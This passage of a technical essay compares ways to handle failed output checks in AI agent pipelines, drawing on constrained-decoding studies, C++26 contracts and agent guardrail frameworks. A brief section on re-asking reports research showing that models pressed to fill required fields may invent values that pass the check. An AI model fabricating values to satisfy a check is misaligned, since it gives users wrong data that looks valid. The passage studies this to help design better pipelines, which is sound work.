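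Some customers were still on the older version of the program, which received the same list but kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who did not use the score noticed nothing, but those who blocked bots turned away many real visitors. At 13:05, before they had fixed the cause, engineers moved two affected products back to this older version because the fault did less harm there.

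Arguably, exceeding the limit should only have degraded the service. The program could have kept using the previous list, as the engineers eventually made it do, and slightly outdated bot detection would have been a minor problem. Cloudflare's plans support this view. It promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as users' files, add more switches for turning off individual features across the network, and review how each part of the program fails.

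In *Assert in production*, dtornow argues instead that the program was right to crash, and blames the outage on the failure to recover afterwards. dtornow's company, Resonate, keeps more than 200 assertions active in its server. The essay contrasts the outage with Cloudbleed, a 2017 incident in which a Cloudflare program read past the end of a section of memory, kept serving requests and leaked sensitive data. A few hours offline would have been better than that leak. In dtornow's view, a system must survive the crash of any component anyway, so crashing turns an unpredictable fault into one the system is built to handle.

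That argument works well for Cloudbleed, where nobody could say what the program would do next. It works less well for a list that is too long, because the program had counted the features before using them, its memory was intact, and the limit of 200 was a memory budget, not a condition for correct operation. Restarting also helps only if something has changed. The network recovered whenever a good list arrived, but once every list was bad, no restart could have brought it back. dtornow concedes that most engineers would treat the long list as bad input and return an error. They would be right by Khlebnikov and Lakos's test, because the list reached the program separately and changed every few minutes.

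On either reading, the crash should not have spread so widely. Cloudflare sent each new list to its whole network within minutes. Trying the list on a few machines first would have contained the damage, though Cloudflare wants these lists to spread fast because attackers change tactics quickly.

Suppose the invoice agent checks phone numbers against a list of valid country codes, and a nightly update corrupts the list. If the check fails closed, it rejects the phone number on every invoice, and setting aside one invoice at a time does not help because they all depend on the same list. The check should go back to yesterday's list or leave the numbers unchecked. Carrying on can also go wrong, as it did in the older Cloudflare program, where zero was a valid score and customers' rules acted on it. A pipeline that skips a check should record the field as "unknown" and not fill in a default that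 a later step could mistake for a real value.

### C++26 contracts

Anyone who writes a check has to guess how much harm a halt would do in somebody else's system. C++26, the new version of C++, lets whoever compiles the program decide whether a failed check halts it, by selecting one of four modes. Its checks, called contracts, are preconditions and postconditions like those in Meyer's Eiffel, along with conditions that a programmer can place anywhere inside a function.

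| Mode | Does the program test the condition? | What happens if the condition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | The program continues without noticing |
| Observe | Yes | It calls a function that reports the violation, then continues |
| Enforce | Yes | It calls the reporting function, then ends |
| Quick-enforce | Yes | It ends at once, without a report |

Ignore has the same effect as NDEBUG, and observe resembles the kernel's WARN. Quick-enforce produces less code than enforce and runs nothing more in the program once a check has shown it to be wrong. A company can replace the reporting function to send violations to its own logging system.

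The C++ committee finished its technical work on C++26 in March 2026, then prepared the text for an international approval ballot (Sutter, *C++26 is done!*, 2026). The committee included contracts despite the objection of Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, according to the programming site wro.cpp. In June it extended contracts to virtual functions, where the program chooses which version to call while running, but only in the draft of the next standard, C++29 (Sutter, *Trip report*, 2026).

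Critics of the design object that programmers cannot specify in the code that a particular check must always run. A precondition meant to prevent a security hole gives no protection if someone builds the program in ignore mode. Parts of one program can also use different modes. If two parts contain a copy of the same small function, the build tools normally keep only one copy, which may be the one without the check. Critics also dislike observe mode because it lets a program keep running after a failed check shows that one of its assumptions is false. Supporters reply that a library's author cannot know whether the library will be used in a game or a medical device, and that observe mode lets a team try out a new check on working software before the check can stop the program.

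The invoice company could use observe mode that way, running its phone rule for a month and reading the reports before letting the rule block anything. Letting the people who run the system choose the mode also suits harmless fields, because a vendor that sells the agent cannot know that this customer never uses the phone number. But C++ compilers normally apply a mode to at least a whole file of code, and the payment check may be in the same file. An agent pipeline can store a mode for each check. The company could then set the phone rule to observe and the purchase-order rule to enforce, and require a second person's approval to change the purchase-order rule.

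## The case for enforcing the output format during generation

Halting, logging and retrying all happen after the model has produced an output. A third group of engineers would rather prevent malformed outputs. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, with named fields inside braces, and JSON Schema is a standard for writing schemas for it. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* presents the approach of .txt, the company that makes the Outlines library. It argues that regenerating an output after a failed check multiplies the cost, adds seconds or minutes, and may never succeed. It says that using the schema during generation makes invalid outputs "impossible rather than merely detectable".

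Constrained decoding enforces the output format during generation. If it works as described, the format check never fails, so the invoice agent never has to ask the model again to fix the format, and nobody has a reason to comment out the check.

### Masking one token at a time

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program around it picks one, either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the most probable. Constrained decoding adds a step before the pick. The program works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. Engineers call this masking. Leaving out the prompt, which stays the same throughout, the formula in Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, is

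$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $V_C$ is the set of allowed tokens. The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes their probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose one step of the invoice agent must return an object with a single date field, written as four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. The page has "24 September 2026", and the programmer forgot to mention the format in the prompt. Some of the generation steps might look like this, with invented probabilities.

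| Text so far | Model's probabilities for the next token | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Here` 60%, `{"` 40% | `{"` 100% |
| `{"date": "` | `24` 70%, `2026` 25%, `September` 5% | `24` 74%, `2026` 26% |
| `{"date": "2026` | `-` 100% | `-` 100% |
| `{"date": "24` | ` September` 99%, `09` 1% | `09` 100% |

Masking works well in the first row, where it removes a chatty introduction that would have broken the program reading the output. In the second row, it can produce an invalid date. The model starts with the day, `24`, which the mask allows because a four-digit year could begin with those digits. The mask then blocks the month's name, so the model has to complete a year in the 2400s. The result might be 2409-20-26, which matches the required pattern even though there is no month 20.

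The mask caused this by looking only one token ahead. It never considered how likely the model was to finish a valid date after `24`. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, contrast token-by-token masking with the distribution that one would ideally want:

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) \propto p(x)\;\mathbf{1}[x \in \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G})]$$

Here $x$ is a whole output and $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G})$ is the set of all outputs that the grammar allows. This ideal distribution discards invalid outputs and keeps the relative probabilities of the valid ones. In the example, the model without constraints would write 2026-09-24 25% of the time and a valid date starting with 24 only 0.7% of the time, so the correct date would have a 97% chance under the ideal distribution, compared with 26% under masking. Nobody can sample exactly from the ideal distribution in reasonable time,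 but several research groups have developed approximations.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) relates the size of the distortion to the probability the model gives to valid continuations. If they have nearly all the probability, masking changes almost nothing. If they have 1%, as after `24`, the mask forces the model onto a very unlikely path, and these distortions accumulate over the output. A prompt that states the format therefore matters even when a mask enforces it, because the prompt makes valid outputs more likely. Lee and colleagues did not test masking with prompts that omit the format, because that combination produces incoherent text. A tighter schema would also help, since one that allowed only years from 2000 to 2099 would have blocked `24`.

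The time that enforcement adds depends on the software. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two tools, Outlines and XGrammar. Outlines first translates the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules about what may follow each one. This took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. Outlines then slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of five models. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each schema and slowed generation by less than 4%. The invoice agent uses the same few schemas all month, so it could prepare them once and reuse the result.

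### Does a required format make models reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a structured format. They compared a provider's JSON mode, a prompt that only asks for a format, and a two-step method in which the model answers in ordinary language and a second step converts the answer. The two-step method did about as well as free answers, which is unsurprising since both start from the same text, although Llama 3 8B sometimes made mistakes in the conversion. Structured output helped on some classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a medical diagnosis test in JSON mode, and the paper suggests that a narrower choice of answers left less room for error.

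The makers of Outlines, who sell structured generation, disputed the result. Kurt's *Say What You Mean* calls the paper's claims "very serious accusations" and challenges the comparisons behind them. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo found the reply compelling for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a second model to read the answers explained most of the loss. He still thinks structured outputs can hurt performance.

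Later work confirmed that some of the prompts were faulty. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of the prompt for a puzzle with seven possible answers told the model to choose one of four. The puzzle is about tracking objects as people swap them, but some of its worked examples were unrelated questions on topics such as Ethiopian runners. These mistakes make the 2024 numbers hard to rely on, but they don't show that the effect is absent.

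### The Format Tax

Comparing JSON mode with free answers changes two things at once, the request for JSON in the prompt and the masking of tokens. Lee and colleagues separated them. Each model answered each question freely, then with a format requested in the prompt, then with the same request plus masking. They tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX with ten models on 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. Six of the models were open-weight, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and four were closed.

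In the open-weight models, the format request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The 3.9 points come from prompts that included both a description of the format and examples. The table averages over three versions of the prompt, so its figures differ slightly. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect was already present before masking.

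| Model | Accuracy of free answers | Change with the format request | Change with request and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| qwen3-8b | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| olmo3.1-32b | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| olmo3-7b | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| smollm3-3b | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| nemotron3-nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| gpt-5-nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| gpt-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
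| claude-haiku-4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| grok-4.1-fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The request seems to be the larger cause of the loss, but the average understates how much masking harms some models. Masking nearly doubled the loss for olmo3-7b. On the mathematics problems in JSON, qwen3-32b lost 6.8 points from the request alone and 12.7 with masking added.

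The three newer closed models performed almost as well with a requested format as without one, and two of them did clearly better with it on the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from the companies training these models on structured output or from something else. Since the loss nearly disappears in some models, structured output does not have to make models perform worse.

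One of the three, gpt-5.4-nano, did very badly under masking in formats other than JSON. On the mathematics problems, it lost 59 points in XML and 29 in LaTeX, but gained two in JSON. Its answers shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7%, against 29.5% for gpt-5.4-nano. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON. The problem is not apparent from the averages, and a format check would have passed every one of those answers.

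One proposed explanation for the loss in open-weight models is that a required format changes how much the model writes. In 71% of about 110,000 comparisons, the structured answer was shorter than the free one, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Where the format shortened or lengthened the answer most, more than 40% of previously correct answers became wrong, and the pattern was the same with and without masking. This is only a correlation, and the hardest questions might also be the ones whose answers change most in length. But it fits the idea that models do part of their reasoning in the text they write, and that a format with a field for the answer encourages them to skip some of that reasoning.

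Lee and colleagues collected one randomly sampled answer per question and used simple schemas. They warn against applying their results to function calls, where a constraint may express what makes the call correct. Many of the invoice agent's outputs are such calls.

### Equal prompts and strict scoring

*Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) goes further and argues that appropriate masking does no harm at all. Nguyen and colleagues hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and look only at the final answer. If the correct answer $Y^*$ fits the schema, every token in it survives the mask, and each step either leaves its probability alone or scales it up:

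$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\geq\; P(Y^*)$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so masking cannot make the correct answer less likely. In the bad example above, it raised the chance of the correct date from 25% to 26%, but it also raised the chance of a date in the 25th century from under 1% to 74%. Without the mask, the model would have written the date in words most of the time, which the program could have detected. The proof does not account for this replacement of invalid answers with valid but wrong ones.

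The case for enforcement also depends on the mask covering only the answer. If the model has to reason inside the JSON object, the mask restricts its reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could then be positive or negative.

In experiments with eleven open-weight models, masking matched or beat the same prompt without masking in almost every comparison. Where a model already followed the format, a mask that enforced only the format usually changed nothing. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% with or without the mask on a test that asks for the last letters of four names joined together. Some gains elsewhere were large. Gemma2-9B, when asked for JSON on grade-school mathematics, scored 0% without masking and 86.7% with it.

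Gemma2-9B's gain came from producing parsable answers, not from better arithmetic. Only 0.2% of its unmasked replies could be parsed in the required form, and Nguyen and colleagues count an unparsable answer as wrong, even if it is correct JSON inside a Markdown code fence (the backticks that chat models often put around code). Lee and colleagues accept a correct answer in any form. They found that masking raised the share of valid outputs in the open-weight models from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Masking makes answers usable that a strict parser would have rejected, but it does little for the reasoning behind them. Whether a company gains from it depends on how lenient its parser already is.

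Both papers also find that reasoning inside JSON can greatly reduce accuracy, whether or not a mask enforces the format. On the last-letters test, Llama3-8B scored 0% when asked for JSON without a mask, 2% with one, and 71% when it could reason freely and the mask applied only to the final answer. Masking did improve on unmasked JSON, but the 71% is the comparison that matters to a user.

Nguyen and colleagues found the most consistent gains from masks that also limit the answer's content. On the last-letters test, they required exactly four letters. One model worked out correctly that the letters were o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". With the four-letter requirement, it wrote "oyaa". Adding such a limit to a mask that already enforced the format improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points. The invoice agent could similarly restrict the currency field to the currencies the company trades in.

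*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, found that masking itself lowered accuracy in all three models it tested. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, and enforcing the format then lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a result the paper describes as noisy) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier measurement gave Qwen a misleadingly low score of 27.2% because the model was cut off before it had finished thinking. Three models is a small sample, but a 25-point loss is too large to ignore, and neither of the other two papers tested Llama-3.1-8B.

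### Valid objects with wrong contents

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave 1,000 short problems to each of three models small enough to run on a phone or a laptop (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters). When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were correct. When a mask enforced a schema with room only for the answer, all outputs were valid and 11.0% of answers were correct. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

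Accuracy fell most on two-step arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%. A schema with only an answer field leaves the model no room to work the problem out. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a grammar with a finite number of possible outputs, and no space for intermediate reasoning, limits the kinds of problem a model can solve. But the company would have noticed less difference than the 8.7-point fall in accuracy implies, because many of the correct answers in the first condition were inside malformed objects that a program could not use. The share of usable correct results fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with the mask.

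In Ray's most alarming result, a model with 1.5 billion parameters received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to return the tool's name and its arguments. It got 91.5% of the calls correct with a prompt alone and 48.0% with the schema enforced, though every call was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the new errors were in the duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a real calendar would have accepted.

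This result is hard to explain by ordinary masking, because the mask had almost nothing to remove if the model already produced a valid object every time. The cause may be something that a schema check ignores, such as the field order or spacing that the decoding software imposes, or it may be a fault in the software. Ray treats the numbers as a property of the whole installation, including the decoding engine, and SmolLM2's accuracy changed when he switched engines. The result doesn't justify concluding that schemas halve the accuracy of tool calls, but it is a good reason to compare results before and after turning on a schema.

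Chavan's results are more favorable. He tested five models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks, mostly producing JSON, extracting data and calling functions. Masking made every output valid and never lowered a model's average content score by more than a rounding error. The smallest Llama model's score rose from 0.77 to 0.99. In a task involving a receipt, two models without masking wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, when the schema required a number. Masking eliminated this error. These tasks need little reasoning, which may be why the results differ from Ray's. Each model produced only 14 outputs per condition, though, so a single invalid output changes its validity rate by about seven percentage points.

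Masking did not ensure that the models completed the task. One task required a web search followed by an email, and the smallest Qwen model made only the search, with or without a mask. Its output was still valid because the schema required at least one call. The small Llama model made both calls with one of the masking tools, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The invoice agent would have the same trouble with its date rule. With a mask and a matching prompt, the model would convert dates in words to the form 2026-09-24, so those invoices would no longer stall. But where it would otherwise have written "30 days net", it would now have to write some date, and the pipeline would pay the supplier according to that date. The schema should therefore let the model return an explicit empty value when the page has no date.

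A rule that might be wrong is safer as a check than as a mask, because a check makes the rule's mistakes visible. If a rule accepts only digits in an invoice number and a supplier uses "A-2207", a check raises a false alarm, and sooner or later an engineer finds the faulty rule. A mask makes the model write something else, probably 2207, without raising an alarm, so the company ends up with a wrong invoice number that looks right.

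### Reasoning first and formatting second

If the harm comes from making a model reason and format at once, the obvious remedy is to separate the two. In two-pass generation, the model first answers with no mention of a format, and a second call converts the answer. Lee and colleagues tested this on their open-weight models and found that it improved accuracy by 6.8 points on average over a single formatted answer. The improvement was statistically significant in 42 of 72 combinations, and accuracy got significantly worse in only two.

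Some of that gain can't come from recovered reasoning. The second pass started from free answers, but on the science questions two of the models scored 7 or 8 points higher after it than with free answers alone. The second pass may have made answers easier for the scoring program to find, or given the model a chance to reconsider. In writing tasks, where the required format was LaTeX, it recovered only part of the lost quality.

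Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it answers also improved accuracy, by 9.2 points on average, but it made 11 of the 72 combinations significantly worse. It didn't help with writing.

Two passes require two calls, a longer wait and roughly twice as many tokens. For the invoice agent, a second pass at every step would add 200,000 calls a month. *Thinking Before Constraining* proposes a single call instead. The model reasons freely until it produces the marker that ends its reply, and the program then switches on the mask and has the model write the JSON object. This adds 5 to 20 tokens. When an opening brace could also trigger the switch, a brace in the middle of the reasoning cut the model off, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by more than 30% compared with using the end marker alone.

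*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes the same order for a different reason. If the model can read its own free draft while it writes the structured version, valid continuations become more probable, so the mask distorts the output less. On grade-school mathematics with a strict JSON format, drafting first raised one small model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% and another's from 49.4% to 73.9%. These baselines are very low, and a larger model would have less to gain.

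The invoice company could let the model reason freely only in the steps that need it. Copying a supplier's name into a field requires almost no reasoning, so a mask with a matching prompt is probably enough. Calculating the tax on an invoice with three different rates is closer to the mathematics problems in these studies, so the model should do that before it fills in the form.

### An experiment on the remaining dispute

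The studies broadly agree that reasoning inside a rigid format can reduce accuracy, and that reasoning before producing the formatted output avoids most of the loss. They disagree about whether masking reduces accuracy further when the prompt already asks for the same format. Lee and colleagues found a further loss of 1.6 points, Nguyen and colleagues found none, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* found a loss of up to 25 points.

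These differences might come from the models, but the studies also differed in how they scored answers and chose tokens. Lee and colleagues sampled tokens at random, while Nguyen and colleagues took the most probable token in most of their tests. To settle this, researchers would have to run the same models in one experiment, including Llama-3.1-8B and the small Qwen model from Ray's calendar test. Each model would answer the same questions from the same prompt, with and without masking, many times per question, in at least two decoding engines, and with enough tokens to finish. The researchers would score every output twice, once counting correct answers only in the required form and once counting them in any form.

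They would also need to save $Z_t$ at every step, which none of these studies reports doing. If masking harms reasoning by distorting the model's preferences, the new errors should be concentrated in outputs where the mask removed a lot of probability. Errors in outputs where it removed almost none would suggest that the software caused them. If masking lowers neither score in any model, Nguyen and colleagues are right, and the large losses in other studies came from prompts or bugs. In half of the experiment, the model should reason freely and the mask should apply only to the answer, because their proof covers that case but not reasoning inside the object.

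The invoice company doesn't have to wait for this. It can run a few hundred past invoices with known answers through its own model, with the mask on and off, and count both the correct fields and the valid ones.

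## The case for matching the response to the violation

A mask can force the invoice total to be a number but cannot ensure that it matches the page, so somebody still has to decide what the program does when a content check fails. The fourth position is that the program's response should depend on the violation.

Many guards around agents can only approve or reject an action. *Safety Sentry* (2026) argues that such systems can only ask the user when they cannot settle a case. It uses three verdicts instead: execute, ask and refuse. The guard in *ElephantBroker* (2026) has five: pass, warn, block, require a person's approval, and require evidence from the agent. Most such systems combine the same few responses to a failed check. From least to most disruptive, the program can warn, repair the output itself, re-ask the model, escalate to a person, or halt.

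### Warning and repairing

A program that warns records the failure and lets the output continue. Warning is suitable when the output is probably valid or nothing later depends on it. It adds almost no overhead at run time, but a later step may use a bad value before anybody reads the log. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the documentation of a library for validating model outputs, calls this response NOOP and lists it among seven actions for a failed check. Programmers set the action separately for each check.

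A check that could not run also needs a warning. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check in its Guardrails library fails to run, for example because its settings name a nonexistent model, the library by default returns the same result as a check that found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this fail-safe mode, but it fails open. A strict mode raises an error instead.

Repairing an output means changing it in code, without another model call. This assumes the model could have meant only one valid output. "24 September 2026" can only mean 2026-09-24, so a few lines of code could have converted the date that stalled the company's invoices.

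A repair can also make text pass the check but change its meaning. In an example in Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, a check for toxic language fails on "damn you!", and the FIX action returns "you!". In another example from Guardrails AI, the library replaces a name and an email address with placeholders and then reports that validation passed. A later step that reads only that report cannot tell altered text from text that passed unchanged.

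Amounts of money are riskier to repair. German suppliers write two thousand four hundred and eighty as 2.480. Suppose the model copies this as text, and the repair treats the point as a decimal point and returns 2.48. If the line items are 1.200 and 1.280, the same repair turns them into 1.2 and 1.28, which add up to 2.48. The check on the sum passes, and the company pays the supplier €2.48. Repairs are safe only where one reading is possible, and the pipeline should keep the original text beside the new value.

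### Strict rejection compared with automatic repair

*LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) compared rejecting a malformed tool result with repairing it. The agents answered questions about company policies from documents that a tool retrieved, and Shams introduced one fault at a time. One fault was schema drift, in which a tool starts returning data in a different shape from the one the program expects. In strict mode, the program rejected any tool result that did not match the schema. In repair mode, it rewrote the result into the expected shape within fixed limits. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 240 questions in each condition. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct, cited documents the tool had retrieved, and rested on the right documents and valid tool calls.

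| Condition | Success, strict | Success, repair |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Schema drift | 0% | 91.3% |
| Conflicting documents | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| Corrupted metadata | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Tool timed out partway | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Out-of-date documents | 0% | 0% |
| No output from the tool | 0% | 0% |
| Permission denied | 0% | 0% |
| Documents from the wrong session | 0% | 0% |

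Under schema drift, strict mode could hardly have scored above zero, because the program rejected each drifted result before the evidence in it reached the model. The success rate with repair is more informative. It almost equals the rate without faults, so repair recovered nearly all the successes lost to drift. This held even for the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 72.1% on repaired data and 72.9% on clean data.

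Repair did not fix the other faults, and it should not have. If the agent has no permission to read a document, the right result is no answer. When the documents came from the wrong session, about 78% of the answers were supported by the retrieved text but still wrong. For example, the model answered 30 days when the applicable policy allowed 45. A check that only compares an answer with its source would pass these answers.

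The experiment favors repair in two ways. Strict mode had no fallback, but at a real company a rejected result might lead an engineer to update the schema. Shams also designed both the drift and the repair, and code written for one kind of drift may fail on another. The questions cover 80 invented policies, with three wordings for each. Still, renamed fields are a common fault in tools, and rejecting good data for weeks because of one would be a poor response.

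In a smaller test, with one model and eight questions under nine conditions, Shams let the program choose among accepting, abstaining, rejecting and retrying a limited number of times. The program answered correctly in all 24 cases that had a correct answer and declined properly in the other 48. An ordinary pipeline handled 36 of the 72 cases safely. The program gave about as many fully successful answers as the ordinary pipeline (24 compared with 25), so the benefit came entirely from declining when no good answer was available. This is the most direct evidence for varying the response, but 72 cases are too few to say much about other systems.

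### Re-asking the model

Re-asking is based on the assumption that the model can do better if it knows what was wrong. It takes another model call and more time. The documentation for Instructor, a library for getting structured data from models, describes the usual loop in *Retry Mechanisms*. When the retries run out, the library raises an error that contains every failed attempt.

Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, does the same when a tool's arguments fail validation or the model calls a tool that does not exist. By default it allows one retry and then raises an error. But according to Pydantic's *Retries*, the framework counts failures separately for each tool and resets the count when the tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times in one run.

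A retry message has to include the actual problem. The company's re-ask mentioned only that the date field was invalid, so the model returned the same date. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) found a similar flaw in 354 of 1,101 retry messages. In these cases, the model had wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, and the message mentioned only that the program could not parse it. The JSON inside also broke the schema, usually by being too long, so the model could fix the first problem and then fail on the second. All 24 steps that exhausted their retries had received such a message, but nobody has tested whether a better one would have let them succeed. One model, Haiku 4.5, accounted for 350 of the 354 messages.

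*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives an example of a more useful error message. In a text adventure game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. A plain error message would have reported that the command was not admissible. The more useful message identified the failed command and listed the 12 valid ones, including the exact wording for taking the spork from that chest. The model used that command in its next plan and won the game.

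*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends using code to classify the failure, including the problem and the faulty reply in the retry prompt, limiting the number of attempts, and stopping as soon as the model repeats itself. If the program always takes the model's most probable token, an unchanged prompt will produce the same reply.

Re-asks do the most harm when the check is wrong, because they push the model to satisfy it anyway. In one of Instructor's examples, the input gives a pen's price as −5, while the schema requires a price above zero. Instructor then prompts the model to fix the error, but every price that would pass contradicts the input. An invoice with a negative total may be a credit note, which records money that the supplier owes the company. If the check requires a positive total, a re-ask could lead the model to record a refund as a payment.

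*PhantomFill* (2026) studied this pressure with forms whose required fields had no true answer. It reports that two Anthropic models mostly avoided inventing values by replying in prose instead of the required JSON, Haiku in 40 of 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. A program that re-asks after every format error would reject these honest replies and request the form again. Only the combination of a frontier model and a schema with an explicit way to decline avoided both invented values and broken formats. Programmers can provide a way to decline in Pydantic AI by allowing an empty value in the output type, and the framework then accepts an empty reply without re-asking.

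### What DSPy did when retries ran out

DSPy, a framework for building pipelines of model calls, used to make the last step an explicit choice. Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, introduced two kinds of check, Assert and Suggest. Both re-ask the model with its previous output and an error message. They differ once the retries are exhausted. If $\sigma_r$ is the state of the pipeline after $r$ retries and $R$ is the maximum, a failed check leads to

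$$\sigma_r \;\to\; \begin{cases}\sigma_{r+1} & \text{if } r<R\\ \sigma_\bot & \text{if } r\ge R \text{ and the check is an Assert}\\ \sigma''_0 & \text{if } r\ge R \text{ and the check is a Suggest}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma_\bot$ is an error state that halts the pipeline. In $\sigma''_0$, the pipeline logs a warning, resets the retry count to zero and moves on to the next step. In a task that required quizzes in JSON, the checks and retries raised the share of well-formatted quizzes from 37.6% to 98.8%.

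DSPy no longer supports these assertions. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, version 2.6 replaced them with two modules, BestOfN and Refine. The programmer supplies a function that scores each output and a passing threshold. BestOfN runs a step up to N times and returns the first output that reaches the threshold. Refine also has a model write feedback between attempts. If no attempt reaches the threshold, BestOfN returns the one with the highest score, even if every attempt misread the payment total. The pipeline then continues with an output that failed the check, much as it did after a Suggest. A programmer who wants it to stop must test the score separately.

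### Escalating and halting

Escalation works only when a person can settle the question and the work can wait. It takes staff time and causes delay, and the program must be able to pause and resume. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the components needed to register the request, notify the right person, and feed the answer back into the suspended run.

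OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets a programmer mark a tool as needing human approval, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. When the model calls that tool, the SDK pauses without running it and returns a saved state, which the program can store and resume later. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) escalates to a person only as a last resort. It first sends the agent corrective feedback. If the retries run out, it blocks the tool call and alerts a person, attaching the complete history and all the feedback.

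Escalation can fail if nobody answers. OpenAI advises blocking the action in that case, though its advice is specifically for cybersecurity work. The facts may also change during the wait. If a colleague pays an invoice by hand before the approver responds, resuming the run will pay it twice, so the agent should check again for an existing payment after approval.

Halting makes sense only if any further step could do more harm than stopping. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a failed check can trigger a "tripwire", which raises an error and ends the run. The halt may still come too late, because according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, checks on the user's input run alongside the model by default to save time, and the agent may already have used tools when the tripwire fires. A setting makes the model wait for the check.

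The SDK runs input checks only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the last, so a check on payments has to go on the payment tool. The programmer can have that check allow the call, reject it with a message and let the agent continue, or halt the run.

### Offering the agent other tools

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested a monitor that warns the agent when a tool result is in the right format but cannot be true, such as a negative price. The monitor learns what normal results look like from earlier fault-free runs. When a result breaks a learned rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged with a note that names the problem and lists other tools that might help. The agent can ignore the note.

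Four models attempted 80 difficult tasks with planted faults, completing 35 of 320 attempts (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 (28.1%) with it. In a separate test, the gain disappeared when Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A precise description of the fault made no detectable difference, although the test was too small to rule out effects below about 18 points. So if the invoice agent's supplier database returned a tax rate of −19%, the note should point to the supplier's previous invoices as well as reporting that the rate is impossible.

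On 80 other tasks, the monitor added $0.13 to the bill, while a second model that reviewed each tool call before it ran added $9.24. The agent also completed more tasks with the monitor than with the reviewer. But the monitor found only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen its rules, and it did not improve completion on those tasks. It also raised false alarms on fault-free runs. Completion on those runs stayed at 74 of 114, but five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, so an optional note can still mislead an agent.

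### Which recovery works best

A company could try to measure which response works best for each violation. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why such measurements are easy to misread. The study used 12 saved states in which an agent had failed a command-line task. From each state, three models in the GPT-5.6 family made eight attempts at each of three recoveries: retrying the step, verifying the current result, and replacing the agent.

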